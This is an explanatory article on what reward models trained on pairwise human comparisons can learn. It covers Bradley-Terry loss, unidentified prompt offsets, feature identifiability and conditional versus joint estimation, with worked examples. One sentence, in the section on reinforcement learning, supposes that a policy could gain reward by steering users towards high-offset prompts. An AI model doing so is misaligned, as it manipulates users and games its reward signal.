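# What reward models learn about the distribution of inputs when trained on human comparisons

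## What is a reward model trained on, and which distributions are involved?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. A higher score should mean that people would like the response better. Developers train the network on comparisons in which a person has read two responses to the same prompt and marked the better one. They then use its scores as the reward for training a language model, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and from about 2019 on text.

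A set of comparisons contains information about what people prefer and about which prompts and responses are common, since common ones appear more often. Training uses the preferences directly, but it is less clear whether the model also learns how common different texts are. This matters in practice because a model that encoded this information could also flag text that it had no basis for scoring.

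### One comparison, from prompt to gradient step

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips on his first real date, a trip to the beach with a woman he met at a festival. That post is the prompt, x. One model's summary mentions the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous. Suppose a labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks the fuller one. The post, the two summaries and the label make up one comparison. The team released 64,832 comparisons.

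The label is a judgment, so people can disagree about it. In that project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says such labels are shaped by instructions, cultural context and time pressure, among other things. Many current datasets are not labelled entirely by people. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often labelled by language models acting as judges.

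The network that predicts the label usually starts as a language model pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers replace the last layer, which turns the model's hidden state (its internal vector) into next-token probabilities, with a small linear layer that outputs a single number. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the standard version, in which the linear layer acts on the hidden state at the last token of the text, and training usually makes only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Sizes range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

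The network runs twice on each comparison, once on the post with the first summary and once on the post with the second. No part of it receives both summaries together. The two scores meet only in the loss, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

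loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Say the network gives the fuller summary a score of 1.2 and the other one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler had picked the other summary, the loss would have been 1.17. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same two losses, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

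Training then changes the network's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write out the gradient for one pair: it is (σ(d) − 1) times the gradient of the score difference d. For d = 0.8 the multiplier is −0.31. If the two scores were free numbers and the step size were 0.5, one step would raise the chosen score from 1.2 to about 1.36 and lower the rejected one from 0.4 to about 0.24, and the loss would fall from 0.37 to 0.28. The size of the multiplier depends on how wrong the model was:

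| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the label | Loss | Size of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

(*The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes the gradients as largest for pairs with similar scores. That is true only among pairs which the model already ranks correctly; a misranked pair gets a larger multiplier than a tie.)

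In a real network, the scores can't change independently, because they all depend on the same parameters. Xie and colleagues show that the size of the gradient at the final linear layer is the multiplier times the distance between the hidden vectors of the two responses. Anything the two vectors have in common cancels, so the comparison doesn't train that layer on it. This may well include much of what the vectors encode about the post, since both come from texts that begin with it.

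### What the scores are used for

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several responses to one prompt, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. Developers call this best-of-n sampling. Like training, it only compares scores for responses to the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning goes further. The procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models draws a customer's prompt at random, lets the language model write a response, and has the reward model score it. An algorithm called PPO then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this setting the language model goes by the name of the policy. The score is not the whole reward, though. Stiennon and colleagues write the full quantity as

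R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the supervised model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The subtracted term lowers the reward of a response that the policy now produces much more readily than the starting model did. One of their two reasons for including it is to keep the policy's responses from becoming too different from those on which they trained the reward model. So the pipeline does contain an estimate of how usual a response is, but that estimate comes from π₀, a language model, and the designers added it from outside the reward model.

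Developers also use scores to filter data, by scoring a large pool of prompts with their responses and keeping the pairs that clear a threshold. The toolkit *CuratorKIT* (2026) includes such a filter, with a threshold of 0.7 in its example configuration, although its scores come from a language model that applies a written rubric, not from a network trained on comparisons. Filtering compares the scores of responses to different prompts, while the usual training data only compares responses to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) examines reward models used for filtering and reports that the mean scores of released models differ between groups of prompts.

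### Three distributions behind one dataset

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, set out how such a dataset comes about. A prompt comes from a fixed distribution. Given the prompt, a set of responses comes from a joint distribution over responses. Given the prompt and the responses, a labeler's ranking comes from a choice model, which for two responses is the Bradley-Terry model. With z for the label, the probability of one complete comparison is a product:

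p(x, y₁, y₂, z) = p(x) · p(y₁, y₂ | x) · p(z | x, y₁, y₂).

The factor p(x) is the prompt distribution. For InstructGPT, it consisted mainly of prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground, an online interface to its models, plus prompts that labelers wrote, so it had little to do with how often people in general ask a given question. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with others and kept at most 200 per user. The reward model's 33,000 training prompts came from the resulting set. Among the customers' prompts, 45.6% asked for text generation and 3.5% for classification, and the dataset as a whole was over 96% English.

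How the loss weights pairs can also change the effective prompt distribution. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. If every pair had equal weight, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four. The researchers processed all pairs from one prompt together and averaged the loss over them, mainly because the model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset. Lambert points out that the averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating the loss.

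The candidate distribution, p(y₁, y₂ | x), depends on who or what wrote the responses. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the original posters. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from supervised models, and some used responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. These choices affect what the reward model can learn about quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected response is obviously bad, which may teach the model coarse preferences about refusals or format but nothing about subtle differences in truthfulness.

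Of the three factors, the reward model represents only the label factor, p(z | x, y₁, y₂). Disagreement among labelers limits how accurately it can predict their choices. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%.

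### Two meanings of "input"

The phrase "the distribution of inputs" is ambiguous because "input" has two uses in this literature. When Ouyang and colleagues describe labelers choosing an output "for a given input", the input is the prompt, which is what the policy receives before it produces a response. In the code that Lambert prints for a reward model, the variables named as inputs contain the prompt and the response joined together, because the reward model receives both.

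"The distribution of inputs" can refer to two distributions. The policy's inputs are prompts, with distribution p(x). The reward model's inputs are prompts paired with responses, and their distribution is p(x) multiplied by the probability of a single response given x, which follows from the candidate distribution. An ordinary prompt can therefore be part of an unusual input to the reward model. For example, a request to summarize a Reddit post is an ordinary prompt for Stiennon's reward model, but that request paired with a summary that repeats one word forty times is a very unusual input. Below, "input" alone means the reward model's input.

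### Where the parameters occur

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Writing θ for the parameters of the reward model:

log p(x, y₁, y₂, z) = log p(x) + log p(y₁, y₂ | x) + log p_θ(z | x, y₁, y₂).

Only the last term contains θ. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the θ that maximizes the sum of these logarithms over the dataset. The other two terms have zero gradient with respect to θ, so they can be dropped without changing the answer, as is standard. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), for example, writes the likelihood from the start as a product of label probabilities given the prompt and the two responses. The sum of the remaining terms, with the sign reversed, is the Bradley-Terry loss. Fitting the first two terms as well would mean estimating a joint model, which would need parameters for them.

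Suppose one prompt makes up a tenth of the dataset and another makes up one part in ten thousand. Their log p(x) terms are −2.3 and −9.2. If the chosen response scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one for both prompts, the label term is −0.37 for both, and no change to the reward model can change either log p(x) term. The same holds for a candidate response that the generating model writes very often and one that it wrote once.

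When developers repeat the process, the policy trained against one reward model may write responses for the next round of comparisons. The candidate distribution then depends on that earlier reward model, whose parameters are already fixed. The new reward model's comparisons don't change while it trains.

Frequency still matters because the common prompt in the example contributes a thousand terms to the sum for each one from the rare prompt, and a network with limited capacity will tend to fit the common prompt better. If the Bradley-Terry assumption cannot match people's actual choices, the best-fitting scores also change with the sampling distribution, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves. In both cases the input distribution affects the model's label predictions, but the model does not have to predict the input distribution itself. *What Does Preference Learning Recover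 from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) accordingly identifies the conditional distribution of preferences given the prompt and the pair as the basic object that comparison data encode.

This argument covers only the loss, but what a network learns also depends on its initialization and its data. A reward model's backbone was first trained to predict the next token, which means fitting a distribution of text, and one pass over tens of thousands of comparisons may not erase what it learned. Labelers may also tend to choose responses that happen to be typical of ordinary writing, in which case a score that tracks their choices will partly track typicality too. The likelihood alone therefore doesn't determine how much information about its inputs a reward model ends up carrying, or whether anyone can recover that information from the scores.

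## What does a comparison loss leave undetermined?

Adding the same constant to both scores in a comparison leaves its loss unchanged, and the constant doesn't have to be the same for every prompt. A model could add 100 to all its scores for one prompt and subtract 7 from all its scores for another, and its training loss would stay the same. Let c(x) be any such constant, called the prompt offset below, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses to one prompt,

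r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x)

= r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The loss is a function of this difference. Pairwise accuracy (the share of comparisons in which the chosen response scores higher) and the ranking of the responses to a prompt depend only on its sign. All three are therefore the same for r and r′. Zhao states the result as a proposition about preference probabilities. *Poolwise* adds that c may depend on anything the responses to a prompt have in common, not only on the prompt.

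Statisticians would say that the offset is not identified, meaning that even unlimited comparisons would not determine it. Take two prompts, A and B, with two responses each, and two reward models:

| Response | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 1 |
| A2 | 3 | 0 |
| B1 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 0 | 3 |

The two responses to each prompt differ in reward by 1 under both models, so both models give a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73 that a person prefers A1 to A2, and the same probability that a person prefers B1 to B2. No set of labels on these pairs can favor one model over the other. Either model leads a developer who keeps the best response to each prompt to choose A1 and B1, but if the developer pools the four responses and keeps the top two, the first model selects both responses to A and the second selects both responses to B.

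Comparisons between responses to different prompts would separate the two models. If a person compared A1 with B1, the first model would give A1 a 0.95 probability of being preferred and the second would give it 0.05. Zhu and colleagues note that their theory extends to such comparisons. Ratings would also separate the models because, as *Poolwise* points out, a regression loss, which penalizes the squared gap between a score and a rating, changes with the offset. If raters had given the four responses 4, 3, 1 and 0, the first model would have no error and the second would have an average squared error of 9.

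A trained network still has a particular offset for each prompt. The offset comes from the network's initialization and from training, because the parameters that change to fit the score differences also shift all the scores for a prompt together. The offset could equal log p(x), in which case the scores would encode how common each prompt is, but the loss gives no reason to expect this.

The loss does determine the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in the table would change the gaps from 1 to 2 and the probabilities from 0.73 to 0.88, and enough labels would make it possible to tell the two apart. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on model personalization, shows that this depends on fixing the temperature τ that divides the score differences, because multiplying the scores and τ by the same number changes no probability. Standard reward models set τ to 1 by convention, so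 the size of their score gaps reflects how consistently labelers choose.

### Counting the free constants

Older applications of the Bradley-Terry model, such as ranking sports teams, usually leave only one constant undetermined. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines identifiability relative to a comparison graph, which has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that someone has compared. If the graph is connected, a single constraint, such as making the scores sum to zero, is enough to fix every score.

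In reward-model data, each node is a prompt paired with a response, and no edge joins responses to different prompts. The graph therefore has at least one separate piece per prompt, each with its own free constant, so InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts give at least 33,000 free constants. One prompt can also have several pieces. If labelers compare response P with Q and response S with T, but neither P nor Q with S or T, the data don't determine whether P is better than S.

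This count treats every score as a separate number, but a network computes all of them from shared parameters. Sharing is necessary because, if the two scores in a pair with a single label could vary freely, widening the gap between them would always lower the loss, and no finite scores would fit best. Sharing also lets comparisons on one prompt inform the scores on another. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, argues that the classical results still limit what such a network can learn, so its scores are meaningful only up to an added constant, and only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If labelers compared poems only with poems and programs only with programs, their labels would give no basis for scoring a poem against a program.

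### Which features can a model learn from comparisons?

A linear reward makes the effect of sharing explicit. Suppose that r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of features of the prompt and response, and θ contains one weight per feature. The score difference is then θ · d, where d = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The second derivative of the loss with respect to θ is

p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The matrix d dᵀ has the product of the i-th and j-th feature differences in row i and column j. Statisticians call this second derivative the information in the comparison. Where it is zero in some direction, the loss is flat in that direction and the comparison doesn't constrain θ there.

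Consider a reward with three features. The first is 1 if the prompt is a medical question. The second is 1 if the response contains a caveat. The third is the product of the two, so it is 1 only for a caveat in answer to a medical question. Labelers compare responses with a caveat to responses without one:

| Prompt and response | Medical prompt | Caveat | Medical prompt × caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
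| Medical, with caveat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medical, without caveat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Difference* | *0* | *1* | *1* |
| Other, with caveat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, without caveat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Difference* | *0* | *1* | *0* |

The first feature never differs within a pair, so its row and column in the information matrix are zero for every comparison. Its weight can therefore take any value, but the comparisons determine the other two. If labelers prefer the caveat in 50% of the pairs with other prompts and in 88% of the pairs with medical prompts, the second weight is 0 and the second and third sum to log(0.88/0.12), or 2.0, so the third weight is 2.0.

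So comparisons do train the model to use information about the prompt. To fit these labels, it has to recognize medical questions, because the value of a caveat depends on whether the question is medical, but it does not have to represent how common such questions are. Their frequency affects only how precisely the third weight is estimated. If we ignore the factor p(1 − p), the variance of that estimate is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of comparisons with medical prompts. The variance is about 25 times larger for q = 0.01 than for q = 0.5, but with enough data the estimate converges to 2.0 in both cases.

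Features of the response can be as unlearnable as features of the prompt. Suppose the language model that wrote the responses ends every one with an offer of further help. Both responses in every pair then contain the offer, so the difference in this feature is always zero and the loss does not constrain its weight. The weight is also unconstrained if half the pairs come from a model that always makes the offer and half from a model that never does, because the feature still never varies within a pair, even though it varies widely across the dataset.

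This gap in the data is more harmful than the prompt offset, which cancels whenever someone compares two responses to the same prompt. The weight on the offer doesn't cancel if only one of the responses makes the offer. A policy in training may well stop making it, and the policy's reward for doing so would then depend on a weight that no comparison has constrained.

Features that always change together cause a related problem. If every prompt in the example were medical, every difference would be (0, 1, 1), and the data would determine only the sum of the second and third weights. The comparisons would not show whether caveats are good in general or only in answers to medical questions. *The Missing Coefficients* gives the general rule: two weight vectors produce the same choice probabilities exactly when their difference is orthogonal to every feature difference in the data. The data identify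 the weights if the feature differences span the whole space.

Zhu and colleagues turn this rule into an error bound for finite data. Let Σ be the average of d dᵀ over n comparisons, k the number of features, θ* the true weights and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate. They measure the length of a vector v by ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv), and prove that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ + λI) ≤ C √[ (k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ].

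Here C is a constant, I is the identity matrix, B is an assumed limit on the length of the weight vectors, and γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a large score gap, which depends on B and on the size of the features. The quantity vᵀΣv is the average of (v · d)² over the comparisons, so an error adds to it only by changing score differences on the pairs in the dataset. For an error along the medical-prompt feature, this quantity is zero. Only the λ term remains on the left, and dividing both sides by √λ gives a limit on the error that never falls below C times B, however large n becomes. The data therefore do not tighten the assumed limit on the weights in that direction.

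Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The responses share the first feature, so the only nonzero entry in Σ is for the second. As λ goes to zero, the uncertainty about the first response's score grows without limit, but the uncertainty about the difference between the two scores stays bounded. They therefore subtract a reference feature vector before estimating a score's uncertainty. This doesn't affect which response the model ranks highest.

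The theory assumes fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network. A real network may have no hidden unit that depends on the prompt alone, because its last hidden state mixes prompt and response. Training on differences can then change the offset as a side effect, but the loss is still the same whatever the offset is.

### Earlier versions in economics and epidemiology

Economists know this result from the conditional logit, a model of choice that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Suppose a commuter chooses between car, bus and train. Let zⱼ contain the attributes of option j, such as its cost and travel time, and let s be the commuter's income. If the value of option j is b · zⱼ + g · s, then

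P(choose j) = exp(b · zⱼ + g · s) / Σₘ exp(b · zₘ + g · s) = exp(b · zⱼ) / Σₘ exp(b · zₘ).

Income is the same whichever option the commuter takes, so exp(g · s) cancels and no amount of data on choices can determine g. An economist who thinks income matters has to combine it with something that differs between options. Multiplying income by cost, for example, would let richer commuters care less about the fare. The commuter's income corresponds to the prompt, and the options correspond to the responses. With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

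Matched case-control studies in epidemiology have the same structure. To find out whether an exposure causes a disease, researchers pair each patient with a healthy person of the same age. Suppose the log odds of disease are a + b · exposure + g · age, where the intercept a may differ from pair to pair. Given that exactly one person in a pair is ill, the probability that it is the first one is

σ(b · (exposure₁ − exposure₂) + g · (age₁ − age₂)).

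The intercept cancels, and so does g, because the ages are equal. A study that matches on age therefore can't estimate the effect of age, but it can estimate whether the exposure is more dangerous for older people, because age multiplied by exposure differs within pairs.

In these studies, a pair also contributes nothing to the estimated odds ratio if both people or neither had the exposure. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, only the patient had the exposure in 60, only the healthy person did in 20, and both or neither did in the other 120. The estimated odds ratio is then 60/20 = 3. Epidemiologists accept this loss of data because matching removes differences between pairs that they don't want to model. Comparing responses to the same prompt has a similar advantage, because labelers don't have to decide whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good proof.

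### Which uses depend on the offset?

Reinforcement learning may look like a problem case, since the policy receives each score as an absolute reward and trains on many prompts at once. The offset nevertheless leaves the best policy unchanged. With the penalty described earlier, the objective is the average over prompts of

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)),

where the expectation is over responses from the policy π, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the policy's average of the log ratio in that penalty. Replacing r by r + c adds c(x) to the expectation, because the policy's probabilities for a prompt sum to one. It does not affect the divergence. Every policy's objective therefore rises by the same amount, the average of c(x) over prompts, and the order of the policies stays the same. This includes policies that a network of limited size can represent.

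The formula for the unrestricted optimum confirms this:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where the sum runs over all responses. An offset multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β). If the starting model gives each response to prompt A a probability of one half and β is 1, the optimal policy chooses A1 with probability 0.73, whether the scores are 4 and 3 or 1 and 0.

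The exact gradient of the objective doesn't depend on the offset, but an estimate of it from a few sampled responses may be noisier if the offsets vary widely and the algorithm doesn't subtract a suitable baseline. The proof assumes that the policy can't influence which prompts it receives. In a long conversation, the policy's first reply affects the user's next message, so the policy could gain reward by steering the user towards prompts with high offsets.

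Whether the offset matters for other uses depends on which scores the developer compares:

| Use of the scores | What the developer compares | Does the offset matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy on a benchmark | Two responses to one prompt | No |
| Best-of-n sampling | Several responses to one prompt | No |
| KL-regularized reinforcement learning on fixed prompts | Policies, on the same prompts | Not for the optimum |
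| Routing a prompt to the language model with the higher expected score | Responses to one prompt | No |
| Routing a prompt to a stronger model if the score is low | A score and a fixed threshold | Yes |
| Keeping every response above a threshold | A score and a fixed threshold | Yes |
| Keeping the best 30% of a pool | Responses to different prompts | Yes |
| Ranking language models that answered different prompts | Averages over different prompts | Yes |

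*Poolwise* describes how the offset affects filtering: it changes only how many responses each prompt contributes. Within each prompt, the filter always takes the highest-ranked responses first. Ties aside, suitable offsets can divide the available places among prompts in any way. For example, a prompt with four good responses could contribute none while a prompt with four bad ones contributes all of them.

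Thresholds are also hard to transfer between datasets. *Poolwise* set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. For five of six reward models, the same threshold kept 26 to 35% of the other half, but 46 to 60% of the responses in the successor dataset, HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone, because a comparison loss does not tie any particular score to a level of quality.

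### What comparisons do recover

The proofs so far concern what cancels out of the loss. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* examines what remains, without assuming that people's choices follow any scores at all. It starts from a distribution P over triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and defines the conditional preference distribution as

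ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)].

ω is the probability that the dataset contains this pair with y as the winner, divided by the probability that it contains the pair at all. If y beats y′ in 3 of every 10,000 triples and loses to it in 1, ω is 0.75. If the pair were ten times as common, the counts would be 30 and 10, and ω would still be 0.75.

Scores can reproduce ω exactly if and only if the ratio P(x, y, y′)/P(x, y′, y) equals h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. The score is then log h. Multiplying h by any positive function of the prompt leaves the ratio unchanged and shifts the score by a prompt offset.

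The paper shows that this condition holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws given the prompt. A developer could arrange this by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. The score then equals log[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)] up to an offset, where p₊ and p₋ are the strong and weak models' probabilities for the response. A response that the strong model writes 2% of the time and the weak model 1% of the time scores log 2, or 0.69. A response with probabilities of 0.02% and 0.01% has the same score, although it is a hundred times rarer.

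Conversely, for any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the paper constructs a dataset of independent draws that produces them. It draws the rejected responses from a base distribution μ(y | x) and the chosen responses with probability proportional to μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)). μ cancels out of the resulting preferences, so it can be any distribution that gives every response some probability. Two datasets can therefore contain very different responses and still produce the same preferences, and a model that has learned only those preferences has no information about which dataset it was trained on.

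The paper proves that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the divergence between the true preference probability and the model's prediction, with each pair weighted by how often labelers compare it. If the model can match every preference probability, all the divergences can reach zero together and the weights don't affect the solution.

When no set of scores can match labelers' preferences exactly, the best fit depends on how often they compared each pair. Suppose that for one prompt people prefer response P to Q, Q to S, and S to P, each with probability 0.8. No scores can reproduce this cycle. If labelers see the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If they see S against P a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit puts P about 1.0 above Q, and Q about 1.0 above S. But nobody could work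 out those frequencies from the scores alone, because a dataset with consistent preferences could produce the same scores.

If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model is flexible enough, minimizing the expected loss recovers the correct preference probability for essentially all pairs that the comparison distribution can produce. The paper's theorem does not cover responses that never appear in a comparison.

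With finite data, rare comparisons are a problem too. The paper defines a connectivity degree, which is small when two reward functions can agree closely on the training pairs but still disagree on a test set. Only disagreement within a prompt counts, so a difference in offset doesn't matter. For a linear reward, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ from the error bound, rescaled by how much the features vary in the test set. It is zero in the example where every candidate offers further help, if some test responses don't.

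In a synthetic experiment with 16 items and a small neural network, the researchers varied how they sampled the rejected responses, from almost always low-scoring to almost always high-scoring. Connectivity was low at both extremes, and accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. They attribute this to connectivity being a worst-case measure: when it is low, the data identify some reward functions poorly, but the true one may not be among them.

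## How does estimating a conditional distribution differ from estimating a joint one?

Statisticians often model how labels depend on inputs without modeling the inputs themselves, and reward models are one example. Let u be an input and z its label. For a reward model, u is a prompt with two responses and z is the annotator's choice, but u could also be an email and z whether it is spam. Conditional estimation fits p(z | u), the probability of each label given the input, while joint estimation fits p(u, z), the probability that the input and label occur together. Machine learning researchers usually call conditional models discriminative and joint models generative.

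A joint model always contains a conditional one:

p(z | u) = p(u, z) / Σ p(u, z′),

where the sum runs over all possible labels z′. The denominator is p(u), which measures how common the input is. The reverse doesn't work, because p(z | u) does not determine p(u).

### Two normal classes

Suppose each input is a single number and there are two equally common classes. Inputs in class +1 follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and inputs in class −1 follow one with mean −1 and variance 1. A joint model of these data has four parameters: the two means, the shared variance and the share of class +1. With the correct values, its log-odds for class +1 are

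log [p(+1 | u) / p(−1 | u)] = [(u + 1)² − (u − 1)²] / 2 = 2u.

The matching conditional model is logistic regression, which sets the log-odds to a + bu and fits only a and b. With unlimited examples it finds a = 0 and b = 2, so the two models agree on the label probabilities for every input. The joint model also gives a density, which measures how common values near the input are:

| | Input 1 | Input 10 |
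|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of class +1 (both models) | 2 | 20 |
| Probability of class +1 (both models) | 0.88 | 0.999999998 |
| Density of the input (joint model only) | 0.23 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

An input of 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, so no dataset of realistic size would contain one. Both models still predict its label with far more confidence than they do for an ordinary input, because they extend the line 2u into a region without data. Only the joint model also assigns the input a probability density, which is low enough to show that the input is unusual.

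The values of a and b do not determine that number. A second joint model, with means of +10 and −10 and a variance of 10, has log-odds of (20/10)u, which is again 2u, but its density is 0.063 at input 10 and 0.0012 at input 1. Input 10 is almost impossible under the first joint model and about 50 times as common as input 1 under the second, yet both give the same conditional model. For a reward model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds, so a pair of responses unlike anything in the training data can still have a wide gap between their scores.

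### When do the two methods give the same label model?

The terms for prompts and candidates dropped out of the reward model's likelihood because they did not contain its parameters. Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, derives the general rule in one page. Let θ be the parameters of the label model and η the parameters of a model of the inputs. Together they form a joint model:

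q(u, z | θ, η) = p(z | u, θ) · p(u | η).

A prior p(θ, η) describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone sees the data. Fitting then means maximizing the prior times the likelihood. If the prior treats the two sets of parameters as independent, so that p(θ, η) = p(θ) · p(η), this product splits in two:

[p(θ) · Π p(zᵢ | uᵢ, θ)] × [p(η) · Π p(uᵢ | η)],

where Π multiplies over the training examples. θ occurs only in the first bracket, which is exactly what conditional estimation maximizes. A developer who adds a separate model of the inputs therefore ends up with the same label model as one who ignores their distribution. The same is true for a Bayesian who averages over parameter values, because the posterior distribution splits in the same way.

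The result changes if the parameters are shared. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Bishop and Lasserre, 2007) shows that a prior forcing η to equal θ turns q back into the ordinary joint model. Every input, labeled or not, then affects θ through p(u | θ). In the two-normals example, the same means and variance determine both the density and the label boundary. A developer could estimate the two means from the distribution of a million unlabeled inputs, and would then need only a few labeled examples to tell which mean belongs to which class. With separate parameters, the million inputs would improve the density estimate but leave the label model unchanged.

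Minka concludes that "discriminative training" is a misleading name because it changes the model and keeps the same training principle. Dropping the requirement that the conditional distribution and the input distribution share parameters (θ = η) makes the model more flexible. This reduces bias if the joint model was wrong, but leaves more uncertainty about the parameters.

In intermediate cases, the prior only pulls θ and η towards each other. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, found that a balance between the two extremes works best when labels are scarce. Bishop and Lasserre show why with artificial data. They drew 200 points from each of two elongated normal distributions, labeled only two points per class, and fitted a model that wrongly assumed the distributions were round. The fully joint version placed its boundary at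 right angles to the correct one because it fitted round distributions to elongated clouds. The fully conditional version used only the four labeled points and missed the shape of the clouds. Intermediate versions classified the test points best. They also did best in a task with eight kinds of object, where 40 of the 400 training images had labels.

Most reward models start from weights fitted to a distribution of text, which is a little like a soft tie between θ and η. But the standard loss has no term that keeps the parameters near those weights, though some developers add one by also training the reward model to predict text. The pretraining text also has a different distribution from the prompts and responses in the comparisons.

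### Efficiency and final error

A joint model makes better use of labeled data than a conditional one if its assumptions are correct. In 1975, the statistician Bradley Efron calculated the size of this advantage for classes that are normally distributed with equal covariance. Lee and Wang reprint his results in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* They define excess error as a classifier's error rate minus the lowest possible rate, and efficiency as the joint method's expected excess error divided by that of logistic regression, in the limit of many examples.

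| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 |

The second row is the two-normals example. Excess error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so logistic regression needs about 11% more examples than the joint method to reach the same accuracy. In the last row, it needs almost three times as many as the joint method.

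The loss grows with the distance because labels become more predictable. If an example in class +1 has an input of 3, logistic regression with the correct parameters gives its label log-odds of 6. The multiplier on the example's gradient is then only 0.002, so the example has almost no effect on the parameter estimates. The joint method still uses the input to estimate the mean of class +1.

If its assumptions are wrong, the joint method can end up worse than the conditional one even with unlimited data. Suppose a tenth of the inputs in class +1 come from a normal distribution around 21, and everything else is as before. The joint model still assumes one normal distribution per class, so the fitted mean of class +1 moves from 1 to 3 and the fitted variance rises from 1 to 19. The label boundary, which is halfway between the fitted means, moves from 0 to 1, and the error rate is about 24%.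 Logistic regression is hardly affected, because its log-odds at 21 were already large and positive. Its boundary moves to about 0.05, and its error rate is about 15%.

The fitted joint model also gets the density of inputs wrong. It gives input 10 a density of 0.014, about a sixth of its density for input 1, even though almost no inputs occur near 10. So a joint model can detect strange inputs only to the extent that it models ordinary ones correctly. To do this, a reward model would need a good model of the distribution of prompts and responses.

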